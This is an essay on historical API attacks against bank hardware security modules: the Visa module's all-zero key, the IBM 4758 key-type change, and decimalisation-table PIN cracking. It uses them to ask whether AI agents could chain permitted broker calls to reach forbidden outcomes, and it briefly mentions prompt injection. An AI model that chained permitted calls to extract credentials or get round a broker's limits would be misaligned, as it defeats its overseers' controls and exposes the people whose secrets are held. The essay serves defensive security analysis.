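# Can AI agents reach forbidden outcomes by combining permitted calls? Lessons from attacks on hardware security modules

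## Security interfaces and outcomes that must never be reached

A hardware security module (HSM) is a tamper-resistant device that stores cryptographic keys and uses them on request without revealing them. A program sends the device data to encrypt, sign or check, and the device returns only the result. Banks, certificate authorities and phone operators use HSMs for keys whose theft would let somebody impersonate them or their customers. Software called a broker now does a similar job for AI agents, which are programs in which a language model picks and carries out actions such as sending web requests or running commands. A broker is a trusted program that holds credentials for an agent and carries out limited actions with them, so that the agent never has the credentials itself.

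The bank's program and the agent are in much the same position. Each may make requests but may not have the secret behind them, so the designer has to make sure that no series of permitted requests reveals it. HSM designers repeatedly failed to do this, and researchers published the failures in detail. How far the lessons apply to AI agents depends on exactly what went wrong, which requires some terminology to explain.

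### What an HSM protects, and from whom

The bank HSM began as a defence against the bank's own staff. In 1977 IBM introduced a cash machine system in which a customer's PIN was, in effect, the account number encrypted under a secret PIN derivation key. Anyone who had that key could compute every customer's PIN. *API-Level Attacks on Embedded Systems* (Bond and Anderson, 2001) explains that access controls on the bank's mainframe did not seem enough because too many programmers and operators could have got at a key inside an ordinary application. Vendors therefore moved the keys into tamper-resistant hardware and limited what anyone could do with them. Visa had a further reason to want this once banks began to share cash machines, because a dishonest employee at one bank could then cost another bank money. It wanted to prevent any single employee of a member bank from learning any customer's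 PIN.

An HSM has to keep its keys secret and also limit what callers can do with them. *Cryptographic processors* (Anderson, Bond and colleagues, 2005) describes an HSM that lets a caller check a PIN but not generate one for a new account. It also describes vending machines for prepaid electricity, in which an HSM holds the secret key of each local meter and a counter that stops sales once the machine has used up its credit. The supplier can therefore leave the machine with a village shopkeeper it has little reason to trust.

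Rules like these make up the device's policy, and a forbidden outcome is a state that the policy rules out. The clearest example for the bank is a PIN derivation key known outside the device, and for the electricity company it is power sold beyond the credit limit.

### Handles, attributes and wrapping

PKCS#11 is the most widely used standard interface between programs and HSMs, smartcards and security tokens. It is decades old but still in development. The standards body OASIS (2026) opened version 3.2 to public comment until 17 May 2026. Three ideas from PKCS#11 recur in almost every case.

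A handle is a name that a program uses to refer to a stored key without knowing the key's value. Under OASIS's *PKCS #11 Specification Version 3.2* (2025), it is a number that the interface assigns when a program creates or finds the key. Two programs can use handle 7 for different keys, and a thief who learns the number learns nothing about the key.

A key attribute is a setting stored with a key that specifies what the key may be used for, such as encrypting data or encrypting other keys. Two attributes protect a key's secrecy. In OASIS's *PKCS #11 Cryptographic Token Interface Usage Guide Version 3.2* (2025), a "sensitive" key cannot leave the device in readable form, and an "unextractable" key cannot leave it even in encrypted form.

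Wrapping means encrypting one key under another so that it can leave the device. To unwrap a key, the device decrypts it, stores it and returns a new handle. Owners need to move keys out of the device because devices break, so keys need backups, and because two banks that exchange messages need a key in common. Early HSMs also had very little protected memory. They kept a few master keys inside, as Bond and Anderson describe, and left the working keys on the host computer, encrypted under the master keys. A wrapped key is only as safe as the key that encrypts it, so it matters who can choose that outer key. *PKCS #11 Attributes*, part of Thales' HSM manual, describes an export permission that works much like the ordinary permission to wrap, except that only the device's security officer can set it.

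In its usage guide, OASIS warns that a rogue program on the host computer might steal the user's PIN or change requests on their way to the device. It adds that none of this can compromise a sensitive key, because such a key "will always remain sensitive". But OASIS also explains in the guide that the standard does not restrict which cryptographic operations a user performs after logging in. A rogue program with a stolen PIN can therefore request any operation the device supports, which leaves the key's attributes as its only protection. Even if nobody can switch off the sensitive flag, concluding that the key stays secret requires an argument that no combination of operations available to a logged-in program can reveal it.

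### What a broker does for an AI agent

An agent that works with online services needs credentials, such as access keys for web services or login keys for remote machines. They are usually kept in files or settings that the agent's own process can read. Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026) object in *CapSeal* that this lets an agent both use a credential and reveal it. An attacker can exploit this through prompt injection, which means planting instructions in a web page, message or tool description that the agent will read.

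In the design by Jin and colleagues, as with brokers generally, the agent asks for an action and the broker performs it. The agent first requests a handle for one narrow kind of action, such as sending a request of a fixed shape to a single address. Each time the agent uses the handle, the broker checks that the session is live, the handle has not expired, the message is not a replay, the agent has not used up its quota, and the request fits the handle's limits. If all these checks pass, the broker adds the secret, sends the request, and strips credentials from the response. Jin and colleagues write that the agent "can only trigger actions explicitly authorized by the broker".

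An HSM engineer would recognise nearly all of this. The agent has handles instead of secrets, and there is a policy and a list of permitted requests. The engineer would also recognise the gap. Each authorization covers a single action, so somebody still has to work out what a hundred authorized actions can do in combination.

### Any calls, in any order, with any parameters

HSMs and brokers both have security APIs, which are interfaces through which untrusted code may use a protected resource. An API (application programming interface) is the set of requests, or calls, that one program accepts from another; older papers write "command" or "transaction" instead of "call". The security researcher Graham Steel writes in *Analysis of Security APIs FAQ* that a security API's policy must hold "no matter what sequence of commands in the interface are called", and whatever parameters the caller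 supplies.

Steel distinguishes a security API from a cryptographic API, which only provides functions such as encryption and signatures and lets the program on the host decide how to use the keys. Anderson and colleagues describe the designer of a security API as more pessimistic, usually assuming that an opponent controls the host.

A toy example shows why approving calls one at a time cannot establish Steel's criterion. A laboratory airlock has an inner and an outer door, both closed at the start. Its control panel accepts three calls: open inner, open outer, and close both. The only forbidden outcome is both doors being open at once.

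```
                   open inner
  both closed  ----------------->  inner open
       |                                |
       | open outer                     | open outer
       v                                v
  outer open   ----------------->  BOTH OPEN (forbidden)
                   open inner

  "close both" leads from every state back to "both closed"
```

Each of the three calls is safe from the starting state, because none of them opens both doors. But opening the inner door and then the outer one leaves both open, which is the forbidden outcome. A series of individually permitted calls that ends in a forbidden outcome is an unsafe sequence. Whether "open outer" is safe depends on whether the inner door is already open, so any verdict on the call by itself will be wrong in some states.

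What matters is reachability. A state is reachable if some series of calls leads to it from the start. Let R be the set of reachable states. It contains the starting state, and for every state it contains, it also contains each state that one more call can produce, with any parameters. If F is the set of forbidden states, Steel's criterion is that the two sets have no member in common:

R ∩ F = ∅

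Testing each call once from the start covers only the states one step away.

The repair for the airlock is to keep the panel from opening either door while the other is open. This deletes both arrows into the forbidden state. To prove that the repair works for sequences of every length, it is enough to find a set of states that includes the start, includes nothing forbidden, and has no call leading out of it. The three remaining states form such a set. The proof checks calls one at a time, but it checks each call from every state in the set, which is much more demanding than checking them only from the start.

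The airlock rule "not both doors open" already describes a set of that kind, but an HSM policy usually does not. Suppose the policy is only that no PIN derivation key becomes known. An attacker who has learned a wrapping key has not yet violated it, but may be one call away from doing so. Bond and Anderson note that, in general, once a single key of a given type is known, everything the device will encrypt under keys of that type is in danger. So the designer has to find and exclude every state from which permitted calls can lead to the forbidden one, including states that look harmless.

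The other difficulty is size. In 2000 Anderson asked how anyone could be sure that there was not, as Anderson and colleagues later quoted it, "some chain of 17 transactions which will leak a clear key". IBM's banking interface of the time had about 150 calls, which gives 150 to the power of 17, or roughly 10^37, sequences of that length, even before counting the choice of parameters. Searching them by hand is hopeless, but a program can do better by exploring states, because a great many sequences end in the same state. Steel describes searching for an attack by building a formal model of the interface and the attacker, then testing whether a secret can become known. One way to test this is to check whether a certain state is reachable using a model checker, a program that automatically explores every reachable state of a formal model.

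Researchers already had such tools for security protocols, the exchanges by which two parties set up a secure connection. According to Steel, those tools do poorly on security APIs. A protocol has perhaps half a dozen messages in a fixed order, while a security API has dozens of functions that a caller may use in any order, and the device's stored data changes along the way.

### API attacks and other ways to lose a key

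An API attack is the use of an unsafe sequence against a real or modelled security API. Both criminals and academics have used such attacks. Steel reports that attacks on HSM interfaces in the cash machine network contributed to large-scale fraud, and that since April 2009 the payment card industry's standard for HSMs has required that "unexpected command sequences" not make a device output a readable PIN. Keys also leak in other ways, which need different remedies.

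One is an error in the device's code. The security team at Ledger, which makes cryptocurrency hardware wallets, sent many malformed messages to one vendor's HSM and found about 14 memory-corruption bugs. Ledger's *Everybody be Cool, This is a Robbery!* describes how one of these bugs let the team run its own code on the device without logging in and then take every secret key. The vendor fixed the bugs with a firmware update. Ledger says the work concerned this vendor's implementation of PKCS#11, not PKCS#11 itself. An API attack can work even when the code has no errors, because the flaw is in the specification, and any other device that follows the same specification has the same flaw. Bond and Anderson complained that most research on such interfaces before 2001 had gone into avoiding coding errors or checking that the code matched the specification, and neither would catch a bad specification.

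In one physical attack, Anderson and colleagues mounted a photographer's flash gun, bought second-hand for $30, on a microscope and used its light to change any chosen bit in a microcontroller's memory. This requires having the device in hand, and better hardware makes it much harder. An API attack requires only the ability to send calls, so an attacker can carry it out remotely, and better hardware offers no protection against it.

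An attacker can also break the cipher. DES, which banks used for decades, has keys of only 56 bits, so an attacker who tries keys one after another finds the right one after about 2^55 attempts on average. To fix this, banking interfaces began moving to a stronger cipher, triple DES, in the late 1990s. The distinction between breaking the cipher and attacking the API is not entirely sharp, because some API attacks use calls to reduce the work of a key search. Steel notes that some authors reserve the term "pure API attack" for attacks that need only calls and trivial processing of the answers.

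### Four claims

HSM failures are a useful guide to AI agents only if four claims hold up.

1. Calls that are safe one at a time can combine unsafely in real devices, and not just in a toy airlock. A single documented sequence against a device in service would establish this much.

2. It happens in interfaces that experts built. If only careless designs had failed, the lesson would be to hire better designers. The IBM 4758 is the hard case: according to Anderson, in *Security Engineering*, it was the first commercial product evaluated to the highest level of tamper resistance that the US government then set, and its banking interface turned out to have flaws all the same. By 2005 Anderson and colleagues could write that most cryptographic processors had turned out to have at least one API vulnerability.

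3. The search for unsafe sequences can be automated, and it is within an AI agent's ability. There is early support for the first half, since Bond and Anderson found one of their flaws with a program that chained together the key conversions an HSM allowed. The half about agents needs separate evidence. A model checker works on a formal model that a specialist has usually written by hand, whereas an agent might have only the documentation and a live interface to try things on.

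4. Brokers for agents share the features that made HSMs fail. These are a large set of calls open to an untrusted caller in any order, results from one call that can serve as input to another, and checks that look at one call at a time. This is the claim most open to doubt. Brokers are new, their designs differ, and one that offered a handful of narrow calls with nothing passing between them might escape the problem altogether.

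## Key theft from bank security modules: the Visa and IBM cases

Dennis Longley and S. Rigby published a program that searched for unsafe chains of calls in 1992, eight years before Anderson asked about chains of 17 calls. They had worked with the HSM vendor Eracom, and Anderson and colleagues credit them with seeing early how important it is for a device to keep different types of key separate. Their program found an unsafe sequence in a payment network's design shortly before the builders were due to implement that design.

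### Searching backwards from the secret

Buhle's *Das Longley und Rigby-Tool* explains how the program worked. An analyst supplied the messages an eavesdropper could have recorded, the functions the devices offered, and one item the attacker must not obtain. Each function became a rule listing its inputs and outputs. The program worked backwards from the forbidden item. If the attacker did not already have it, the program looked for a function that produced it, then for ways to obtain that function's inputs, and so on. It stopped when the attacker already had everything needed or when no rule was left to try. If it succeeded, it printed the steps of the attack. If it failed, it printed the items it had been unable to obtain, which proved just as useful.

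The payment network was designed to carry card transactions from shops. Its designers marked every key with a type, using the eight bits of a DES key that normally serve for error checking. Without some such marking, a call that decrypts messages would also decrypt keys, a problem that appeared again in PKCS#11. Longley and Rigby used the program to test whether an attacker could insert a key they knew into the network, marked as the type that protects newly generated keys. An attacker who succeeded could read every key generated afterwards and all the traffic encrypted under those keys.

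The first run failed. One missing item was a key with a particular type mark, encrypted under the device's master key. An attacker without the master key cannot make such an item deliberately but can get one by luck. When the device decrypts a random string, the result is a random key, and one random key in 256 carries any given eight-bit mark. Longley and Rigby added such a string to the attacker's starting knowledge and ran the search again. The second run also failed, but it revealed another missing item that a random string could supply, and the third run found a complete attack. The designers had to rework the whole scheme. Longley and Rigby got permission to publish only the fragment needed to show the flaw, apparently because other networks were already using parts of the design.

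By 1992 the program could chain calls automatically, but people got the idea of trying random strings from reading its failures. A failed search was weak evidence of safety because, as Buhle notes, the program looked only for attacks the analyst had specified, and nobody had proved it would find every attack of that kind.

### What the Visa Security Module was for

Work on the subject started again in April 2000, when Anderson asked his question about 17 calls in *The Correctness of Crypto Transaction Sets*. One of the devices he had in mind was the Visa Security Module, an HSM from the early 1980s with about 60 calls and many clones.

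Anderson had already seen one dangerous call in use, in an HSM he had designed himself. A bank was moving its customers to longer account numbers and wanted them to keep their PINs. It asked for a call that took an old account number, a new one and a PIN, and returned the difference between the old PIN and the new one. Anderson supplied the call and warned the bank to remove it as soon as the conversion was done, but the bank left it in. About a year and a half later, one of the bank's programmers realised that he could work out the managing director's PIN by entering his own account number and the managing director's, and he told his boss.

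A careful reviewer could catch that flaw by reading the description of a single call. The flaws in the Visa module were harder to see because they came from calls that each had a sensible purpose.

Once banks shared cash machines, a customer's PIN had to pass through another bank's computers. If ordinary mainframe software had handled the PIN, a systems programmer there could have read it and forged a card. Bond and Anderson point out that a dishonest customer could also have withdrawn cash, denied it and blamed a bank insider, and the bank would have been unable to rule the insider out. The module was therefore meant to keep PINs secret even from the programmers who wrote the software that called it. Its designers intended only one or two calls to produce a readable PIN or key, and those required a supervisor's password or a metal key turned in a lock. Programmers could make all the other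 calls freely.

### A key of all zeroes

A new cash machine and its bank needed a common key, called a terminal master key. The module generated two random strings, called key shares, and printed each on tamper-evident stationery so that no single person would know the key. Two people each carried one share to the cash machine and entered it by hand. The machine combined the shares using exclusive or (XOR, written ⊕), which gives 0 for each bit where two strings agree and 1 where they differ. Someone who knows only one share learns nothing about the key.

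The module had to compute the same key. When it printed a share, it also returned the share to the bank's computer, encrypted under a master key KM that never left the module. A second call took two encrypted shares and returned their combination, also encrypted under KM. In the notation below, {X}KM means X encrypted under KM.

```
  Intended use
     combine {S1}KM and {S2}KM   ->   {S1 ⊕ S2}KM
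                                      a key that no one person knows

  The flaw
     combine {S1}KM and {S1}KM   ->   {S1 ⊕ S1}KM  =  {0}KM
                                      a key of all zeroes
```

A programmer could supply the same encrypted share twice without knowing what it contained. The exclusive-or of any string with itself is zero, so the module produced a valid terminal master key whose value the programmer knew.

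No PIN had leaked so far, but another call could expose the key from which PINs were derived. Telephone lines were unreliable in some countries, so cash machines had to be able to check PINs while cut off from the bank. The module would therefore wrap the PIN derivation key under a terminal master key so that it could be sent to a machine. The programmer could have the module wrap it under the all-zero key, unwrap it on an ordinary computer, and then compute any customer's PIN.

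So one person could defeat a procedure designed to require two, without opening an envelope or touching the hardware. Anderson's first version of the attack was slower. It used the zero key to test guesses at one customer's PIN and needed about 5,000 guesses on average. Anderson later went back to the module's list of calls and found the version that takes the PIN derivation key itself.

### Two kinds of key with one type

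To stop keys being used for the wrong purpose, the Visa module encrypted each type of key under a different master key, so a key presented as the wrong type would decrypt to nonsense. Bond (2001), in *Attacks on Cryptoprocessor Transaction Sets*, counts nine types. But terminal master keys and PIN derivation keys shared a type, so this defence could not stop one being used as the other.

Terminal communications keys had their own type. The designers put few restrictions on these keys because they protected the integrity of messages to and from cash machines, and those messages were not secret. One call let a programmer enter any chosen value as a communications key. Another encrypted a communications key under a terminal master key so that the bank could send it to a cash machine.

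In the published attack, the programmer entered a customer's account number as a communications key. Then, in the call that prepared the key for sending, the programmer supplied the PIN derivation key where a terminal master key belonged. The module accepted it because the two keys had the same type, and returned the account number encrypted under the PIN derivation key. In this system, that encrypted value is the customer's PIN.

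Bond and Anderson suggest that people had missed this because engineers tend to assume that encrypted data is no longer sensitive, but here the encrypted value was itself the secret. According to Anderson and colleagues, both flaws had gone unnoticed for over a decade.

The all-zero key came to light by inspection, but a program found this one. Bond and Anderson listed how each call converted one type of key or data into another, then had the program compute the transitive closure of the list. This means adding every conversion that results from doing one listed conversion after another, and repeating until nothing new appears. If one call turns A into B and another turns B into C, then "A into C" goes on the list, and can be combined with further conversions in its turn. The program then scanned the finished list for conversions that nobody should be able to perform. The path it found was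 this:

```
  value chosen         communications         value encrypted under a
  by the caller  --->  key              --->  terminal master key

OR a PIN derivation key
```

With only a handful of types, the list stays short no matter how long the sequences of calls behind it are. But a map of types leaves out values. It shows two shares being combined into a terminal key in the same way whether the shares are different or identical, so the map alone would not have revealed the all-zero key.

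### How far one known key reaches

An attacker who knew one key in the Visa module could use it to obtain others. The module had a call that encrypted one terminal master key under another, so anyone who knew one could obtain the rest. It also let a bank send its PIN derivation keys to Visa under an interbank key, so that Visa could check PINs when the bank's network was down. An attacker with the interbank key could get the PIN keys too, and Bond and Anderson mention an incident of this kind. They found a better arrangement in the Prism module, an HSM for electricity metering, which tied each key to the specific key above it, so an attacker who learned one key could reach only the keys directly beneath it.

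Getting that first key was also easier than the length of a DES key suggests. The Visa module would generate as many keys as a caller wanted. An attacker could have it generate 2^16 keys (65,536) of one type and encrypt the same test value under each. Every guess at a key could then be compared with all 65,536 results at once. This cut the average search from about 2^55 guesses to

2^55 / 2^16 = 2^39,

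which Bond and Anderson put at a few days on a home computer of 2001. It worked for eight of the nine types, because the attacker did not care which of the 65,536 keys turned up.

There is no serious doubt that permitted calls could be combined to defeat devices in actual use. Bond and Anderson tested a variant of the key search on a Prism module and extracted its top-level master key. Anderson and colleagues later reported compromising many older HSM designs by the same method. Bond and Anderson found some of the flaws by studying published lists of calls, and real devices may not have behaved as documented in those cases.

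### The IBM 4758: control by n people that two could defeat

The Visa module was a simple device from the early 1980s. The IBM 4758 was a later and more careful design that let a bank specify which member of staff could make which call. Bond and Anderson found that its process for loading the most valuable keys, where a bank would most want strong protection, was weaker than it looked.

Other banks sent these keys in three shares. The 4758's call for entering a share had two modes, one to load the first share and one to combine a further share with those already loaded. A bank could let different people use each mode. With two shareholders, this worked as intended, because neither could enter a whole key alone.

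Suppose a bank split a key into five shares so that five people had to cooperate to load it. One person would get permission to load the first share, and the other four would all get the same permission to combine their shares with it. The device did not track how many different people had taken part, so the first shareholder and any one of the others could load a complete key of their own choosing, however many shareholders there were. Learning the genuine key still required all five. Bond and Anderson proposed making the entry of each share a separate call with its own permission, so that the device could count the contributors.

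### Changing a key's type during import

The 4758 had many more types than the Visa module, and a bank could define its own. IBM represented each type by a public string of bits called a control vector. To store a key K of type T, the device encrypted it under the master key XORed with the type:

{K} under KM ⊕ T

If a caller presented the key with the wrong type, the device would use the wrong decryption key and produce nonsense. Keys sent between devices were protected in the same way, with a transport key W in place of the master key. The receiving device XORed the type claimed by the caller with W, used the result to decrypt the incoming key, and stored that key under the claimed type.

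The weakness is a line of algebra. Suppose the receiving device has, as well as W, a second transport key that differs from it by a known amount:

W′ = W ⊕ T_old ⊕ T_new

Then W′ ⊕ T_new = W ⊕ T_old, because T_new appears twice and cancels out. If a caller imports the key using W′ and claims that its type is T_new, the device decrypts it correctly and stores it under the new type.

The caller does not need to know W to do this. Both types are public, so the difference between them is too. Anyone who enters a share of the transport key can alter that share by this difference. An attacker could thus import a PIN derivation key as an ordinary data key. The device allowed data keys to encrypt anything, including account numbers, so the attacker could then compute PINs at will.

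Bond found the method in IBM's own manual, which presented it as a convenient way to import keys from older products with fewer key types and did not mention how easy it was to abuse. The attacker had to be an insider who had permission to import keys of the new type and could tamper with a key share. On its own, the attack worked only on keys imported from another device, though Bond described an extension that also covered any key the 4758 was allowed to export.

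### IBM's remedy and the trouble with testing keys

IBM saw an early draft of Bond and Anderson's work and suggested testing each key's integrity on import. The bank that generated the key would send a check value with the shares, and a key with an altered share would fail the check.

Bond and Anderson replied that the test's effectiveness depended on who performed it. If the last shareholder did it, he could approve a key he had just altered. If everyone who used a key had to test it first, one dishonest user and one dishonest shareholder could still carry out the attack together. With three shareholders and ten users, there would be 30 such pairs. Splitting the key among more people, which a bank would do to make it safer, would create more such pairs and so make it less safe.

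They also had a more basic objection, that the last shareholder could produce two complete keys, the true one and one with the difference needed for the attack. He could hand over the true key for testing and keep the other. Such a test works only if nobody can use a key that has not passed it. The device could enforce this by holding the key inside until it received the right check value, or by giving untested keys a separate type.

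The older Visa module already did the first of these, although its check values had only six digits. Bond and Anderson thought the procedure for some of its clones was still a model of good practice. Three officials stood around the machine while someone inserted a special physical key, and each official received a printed share and the check value. At the other bank, the new key became live only after all three shares had been entered and matched the check value. The 4758 was a card inside a PC, and its designers had made the procedure more flexible by letting people enter shares separately, so the key's safety also depended on the PC's operating system and network.

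### What formal checks of IBM's advice found

IBM eventually changed the interface and issued three recommendations for preventing the attack. No one tested the recommendations formally until several years later, when Keighren (2006), in *Model Checking IBM's Common Cryptographic Architecture API*, applied a model checker that had rediscovered all the known attacks on the interface. Keighren found that, under certain assumptions, the recommendations did not prevent the attack.

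In *Automatic Analysis of the Security of XOR-Based Key Management Schemes* (2007), Cortier, Keighren and Steel examined the recommendations separately, giving the attacker the same starting knowledge that Bond had assumed. They used a symbolic model, also called a Dolev-Yao model, which treats encryption as perfect and lets the attacker combine everything learned so far.

IBM's first recommendation was to encrypt transport keys under the receiving device's public key instead of sending them in shares, so that nobody would handle a readable share and be able to alter it. But anybody can encrypt under a public key, and IBM's manual gave the format of the message. The model checker quickly found that an attacker could use the new call, which imports keys encrypted this way, to introduce an export key of known value and then export the PIN derivation key under it. IBM conceded this and said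 it would change the documentation, but argued that only an insider could carry out the attack and that the problem was inherent in public-key schemes. Cortier and colleagues proposed that no one person should have permission to use both the new call and the ordinary key import call.

The second recommendation divided the work among five roles, A to E, so that no single person could make all the calls the attack required. But IBM mistakenly remarked in passing that one person could fill both A and B. The person in role A generates all the shares of the transport key and therefore knows the whole key. If that person also worked at the receiving end as B, they could decrypt the PIN derivation key on its way in, without any special sequence of calls. The third recommendation was a set of procedures to ensure that no individual had the chance to modify a transport key, and the model checker found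 no attack when staff followed them.

These searches were thorough only up to a limit, often just three uses of the interface. Even with that limit, the search on the third recommendation took 47 minutes. Cortier and colleagues therefore went on to prove that the corrected versions were safe for any number of uses.

Their proof relies on the fact that, in interfaces of this type, an attacker gains nothing by encrypting something already encrypted. If there are n basic items, such as keys and type codes, XOR can produce at most 2^n combinations of them. Encrypting one combination under another gives at most 2^n × 2^n further results. With 13 basic items, an attacker could therefore learn at most about 67 million things, a large but finite number. Their program started with what the attacker knew, applied every modelled call to it, added the results, and repeated this until nothing new appeared.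 This is the same idea as Bond and Anderson's transitive closure, but it accounts for XOR by working with actual combinations of keys. If the secret is missing from the finished set, no sequence of these calls, however long, can produce it. For the third recommendation, the set stopped growing at 83,317 items, in 1.16 seconds.

With the corrections in place, any one of the three recommendations was enough to keep the secrets from the attacker. A study with another tool, Maude-NPA, supports part of this result. Its results page, *IBM recommendations*, reports that an exhaustive search of one version that followed IBM's advice did not find Bond's attack.

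The proof covers only part of the device. Cortier and colleagues modelled eight key-management operations of the roughly 150 calls, omitting those that produced no keys or that a more general call already covered. The proof also assumes perfect encryption, which is optimistic for a device that still supported single DES. Such a model leaves out attacks that need some key searching and attacks that extract a PIN through many innocent-looking PIN checks.

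### Where the flaws came from

Bond and Anderson trace some of the weaknesses to design choices. The Visa module had too few types to describe what the keys were for. XOR was a convenient way to combine shares and attach types, but it let people cancel out values they did not know. Bond and Anderson concluded that a designer who uses a combining function with such properties has to check every procedure that depends on it for side effects. Bond recommended attaching types with a one-way function, so that nobody could work out the difference needed to turn one type into another.

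Cortier and colleagues report that another researcher verified Bond's proposed changes with a proof assistant, but that the changed interface would not have worked with existing systems. By 2001 the world had more than 600,000 cash machines, run by perhaps 20,000 banks, and Bond and Anderson thought some changes might be almost impossible.

Compatibility also created flaws. IBM's triple DES keys came in two halves. If the halves are identical, triple DES gives the same result as single DES, and the 4758 would generate such keys to work with older equipment. It labelled each half as left or right but did not record which left half belonged with which right half. An attacker could find two of these weak keys by searching, then swap their halves to make a known key that the device accepted as a strong one. The device would then export other keys encrypted under it. Anderson and colleagues estimated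 that this reduced the work of an attack from 2^112 steps to 2^57, twice what single DES would have required.

The number of calls grew for commercial reasons. IBM's early encryption device, the 3848, could not handle PINs properly, so Visa's module took over that market. According to Anderson, IBM responded by adding the Visa module's functions to its own product line, which led to the 4758, and further uses such as electricity meters followed. Roger Needham called this "the inevitable evolution of the Swiss army knife". IBM advertised the resulting set of calls as comprehensive, which made Anderson uneasy because people buy a security processor for the things it will not do. A customer might normally need three or four calls out of 50, but an intruder could still use the rest unless somebody found a way to switch them off.

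The Visa module is evidence that a short list of calls isn't enough to make a device safe. It was the smaller and more specialised of the two devices, and both of its key flaws took only a couple of calls to exploit. Bond found it strange that the simple module and the complex one were both vulnerable to a single corrupt insider. His explanation was that designers have to be explicit as well as brief, and that "the simple ones simplify too severely". The Visa module would have been safer with one more type of key.

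## PIN checks that leak the PIN over many queries

*Decimalisation table attacks for PIN cracking* (Bond and Zieliński, 2003) describes how an attacker can work out a customer's PIN from about 15 yes-or-no answers. The attacker only asks the device to check PINs, which is a routine function. The attacker never learns a key, the device never outputs a PIN, and adding another type of key would not have fixed the flaw.

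### How a bank derived and checked a PIN

A PIN was only roughly the account number encrypted under a secret key. Encryption produces hexadecimal digits, which run from 0 to 9 and then from A to F, and a cash machine's keypad has no letters. Banks therefore used a decimalisation table, which gives a decimal digit for each of the sixteen hexadecimal ones. The usual table leaves 0 to 9 alone and turns A to F into 0 to 5. Bond and Zieliński give this example:

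```
  encrypted account number, first four digits    3 F 7 C
  after the decimalisation table                 3 5 7 2
  offset stored for this customer                4 3 4 4
  PIN (digits added without carrying)            7 8 1 6
```

To let customers choose their own PINs, the bank stored an offset, the difference between the derived number and the chosen PIN. The bank did not treat the offset as secret.

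When a customer typed a PIN, the cash machine encrypted it and sent it to the bank. The bank's program passed it to the HSM with the account number, the offset and the decimalisation table. The HSM derived the correct PIN, compared it with the one the customer had typed and returned the result. The program supplied the table because the interface had to serve banks with different methods, some of which let a bank use its own table. Many HSMs did not treat the table as sensitive and accepted any table.

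Banks knew that a corrupt programmer could use this call to guess PINs, and they had accepted the risk. Finding one PIN took about 5,000 guesses on average. Bond and Zieliński calculated that at 60 checks a second, a programmer could get about 24 PINs in a half-hour lunch break, worth £7,200 at £300 a card. Modules in the 1980s were slower, and banks expected customers to report strange withdrawals before the losses grew. But the banks assumed that a wrong guess rules out only one of the 10,000 possible PINs.

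### What a changed table reveals

Suppose the caller supplies a table that turns 7 into 1 and every other digit into 0. Ignoring the offset, the derived PIN is now 0000 exactly when the original contains no 7, so the caller can find out whether the PIN contains a 7 by checking against 0000. The caller also controls the offset and can change it to find a digit's position in the PIN. Anderson and colleagues call this kind of attack "differential protocol analysis" because the attacker compares runs of one call on slightly different inputs.

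Jolyon Clulow, who had studied the PIN functions closely, is credited with discovering leaks of this sort. One leak he described comes from an error check, and fixing the decimalisation table would not stop it. After decrypting a PIN, the device checks that each digit is between 0 and 9 to catch corrupted data. In one common format, the device unpacks the PIN using an account number supplied by the caller. A false account number changes the resulting digits. Whether the device then reports an error depends on the real PIN, so a caller can gradually narrow down the possible PINs by trying different false numbers.

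The relevant state is the list of PINs the attacker still considers possible. It starts with 10,000 entries, most answers shorten it, and the forbidden outcome is a list with one entry. As with the airlock doors, a call that is harmless while the list is long can reveal the PIN when only two entries are left.

### Thirteen bits, one at a time

Information theory puts a limit on how fast the list can shrink. Picking out one of 10,000 equally likely PINs takes

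log₂ 10,000 ≈ 13.3 bits,

and a yes-or-no answer gives at most one bit. It gives a full bit only when both answers are equally likely. A plain guess almost always gets a "no", so on average it yields only about 0.0015 bits. The question about the 7 does much better. About 66% of PINs contain no 7 (0.9⁴ = 0.656), which makes the answer worth 0.93 bits, some 600 times as much as a plain guess.

Focardi and Luccio (2011), in *Guessing Bank PINs by Winning a Mastermind Game*, proved a slightly higher minimum, because nobody can ask a third of a question. The best conceivable plan would identify 6,384 of the PINs after 13 answers and the other 3,616 after 14:

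(6,384 × 13 + 3,616 × 14) / 10,000 ≈ 13.36

Bond and Zieliński's simplest method finds out which digits are present and then tries their possible orders. A better one chooses each query based on earlier answers, so that "yes" and "no" are about equally likely. Both methods need encrypted copies of a few trial PINs chosen by the attacker, which might be hard to get, so Bond and Zieliński devised a third method that needs only the encrypted PIN that arrives when the customer uses a cash machine. Steel's *Formal Analysis of PIN Block Attacks* (2006) then slightly reduced the third method's average number of queries, according to Focardi and Luccio. Focardi and Luccio reduced it further by treating the problem as a version of the board game Mastermind, in which one player works out a hidden row of coloured pegs from the answers to successive guesses.

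| Method | Average checks per PIN |
|---|---|
| Plain guessing | 5,000 |
| Bond and Zieliński, digits first and then their order | 23.5 |
| Bond and Zieliński, questions adapted to earlier answers | 15 |
| Bond and Zieliński, customer's own encrypted PIN only | 16.5 |
| Steel | 16.145 |
| Focardi and Luccio | 14.47 |
| Proven minimum | 13.36 |

The best known method thus needs only about one query more than the minimum, so attackers could gain little by improving it. Real PINs were a little easier to find than the table suggests, because the usual decimalisation table produces each of the digits 0 to 5 twice as often as each of 6 to 9. A PIN that the customer has not changed therefore has only 13.0 bits of entropy.

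At 15 checks per PIN, an attacker could extract about 7,000 PINs in the lunch break instead of 24, and steal up to £2.1 million. Bond and Zieliński thought one person could withdraw perhaps £30,000 to £50,000 of that a day. They extracted PINs by running the attack on an IBM 4758, but checked only the specification of the Visa module, whose key flaws Bond and Anderson had already published.

### Searching for the best attack with PRISM

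The symbolic models that exposed the flaws in IBM's key management treat a secret as either known or unknown, so they cannot represent a PIN that an attacker has narrowed down to 50 candidates. Steel instead modelled the attack as a Markov decision process, in which someone repeatedly chooses an action and chance decides the result, with known probabilities. Here the attacker chooses each call, and the result is uncertain because the PIN is unknown.

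Banks configure their HSMs differently, with different PIN formats and calls enabled. Steel's *PIN Cracking Schemes* describes a program called AnaBlock that takes such a configuration and builds a tree of every move open to the attacker. Each point in the tree records which PIN digits are still possible. PRISM, a model checker for probabilistic systems, then searches the tree for the attack that finds the PIN in the fewest steps. If no attack can find the PIN exactly, PRISM looks for the one that leaves the fewest candidates.

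In Steel's published example, which uses the error check, all ten values of one digit are still possible and the attacker can choose among several calls. One call produces an error for two of the ten values, and another produces an error for six. The first gives the attacker 0.72 bits of information on average, and the second, which splits the values more evenly, gives 0.97. Choosing the most even split every time is a good rule but not always the best plan, because later calls still have to separate the remaining values. Focardi and Luccio found that forcing their program to make some apparently poor early guesses could help later.

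This kind of analysis can rank configurations by how quickly they leak a PIN, but it cannot show that a configuration is safe. As Centenaro, Focardi and colleagues point out in *Type-Based Analysis of PIN Processing APIs*, it measures exposure only to combinations of attacks that are already known.

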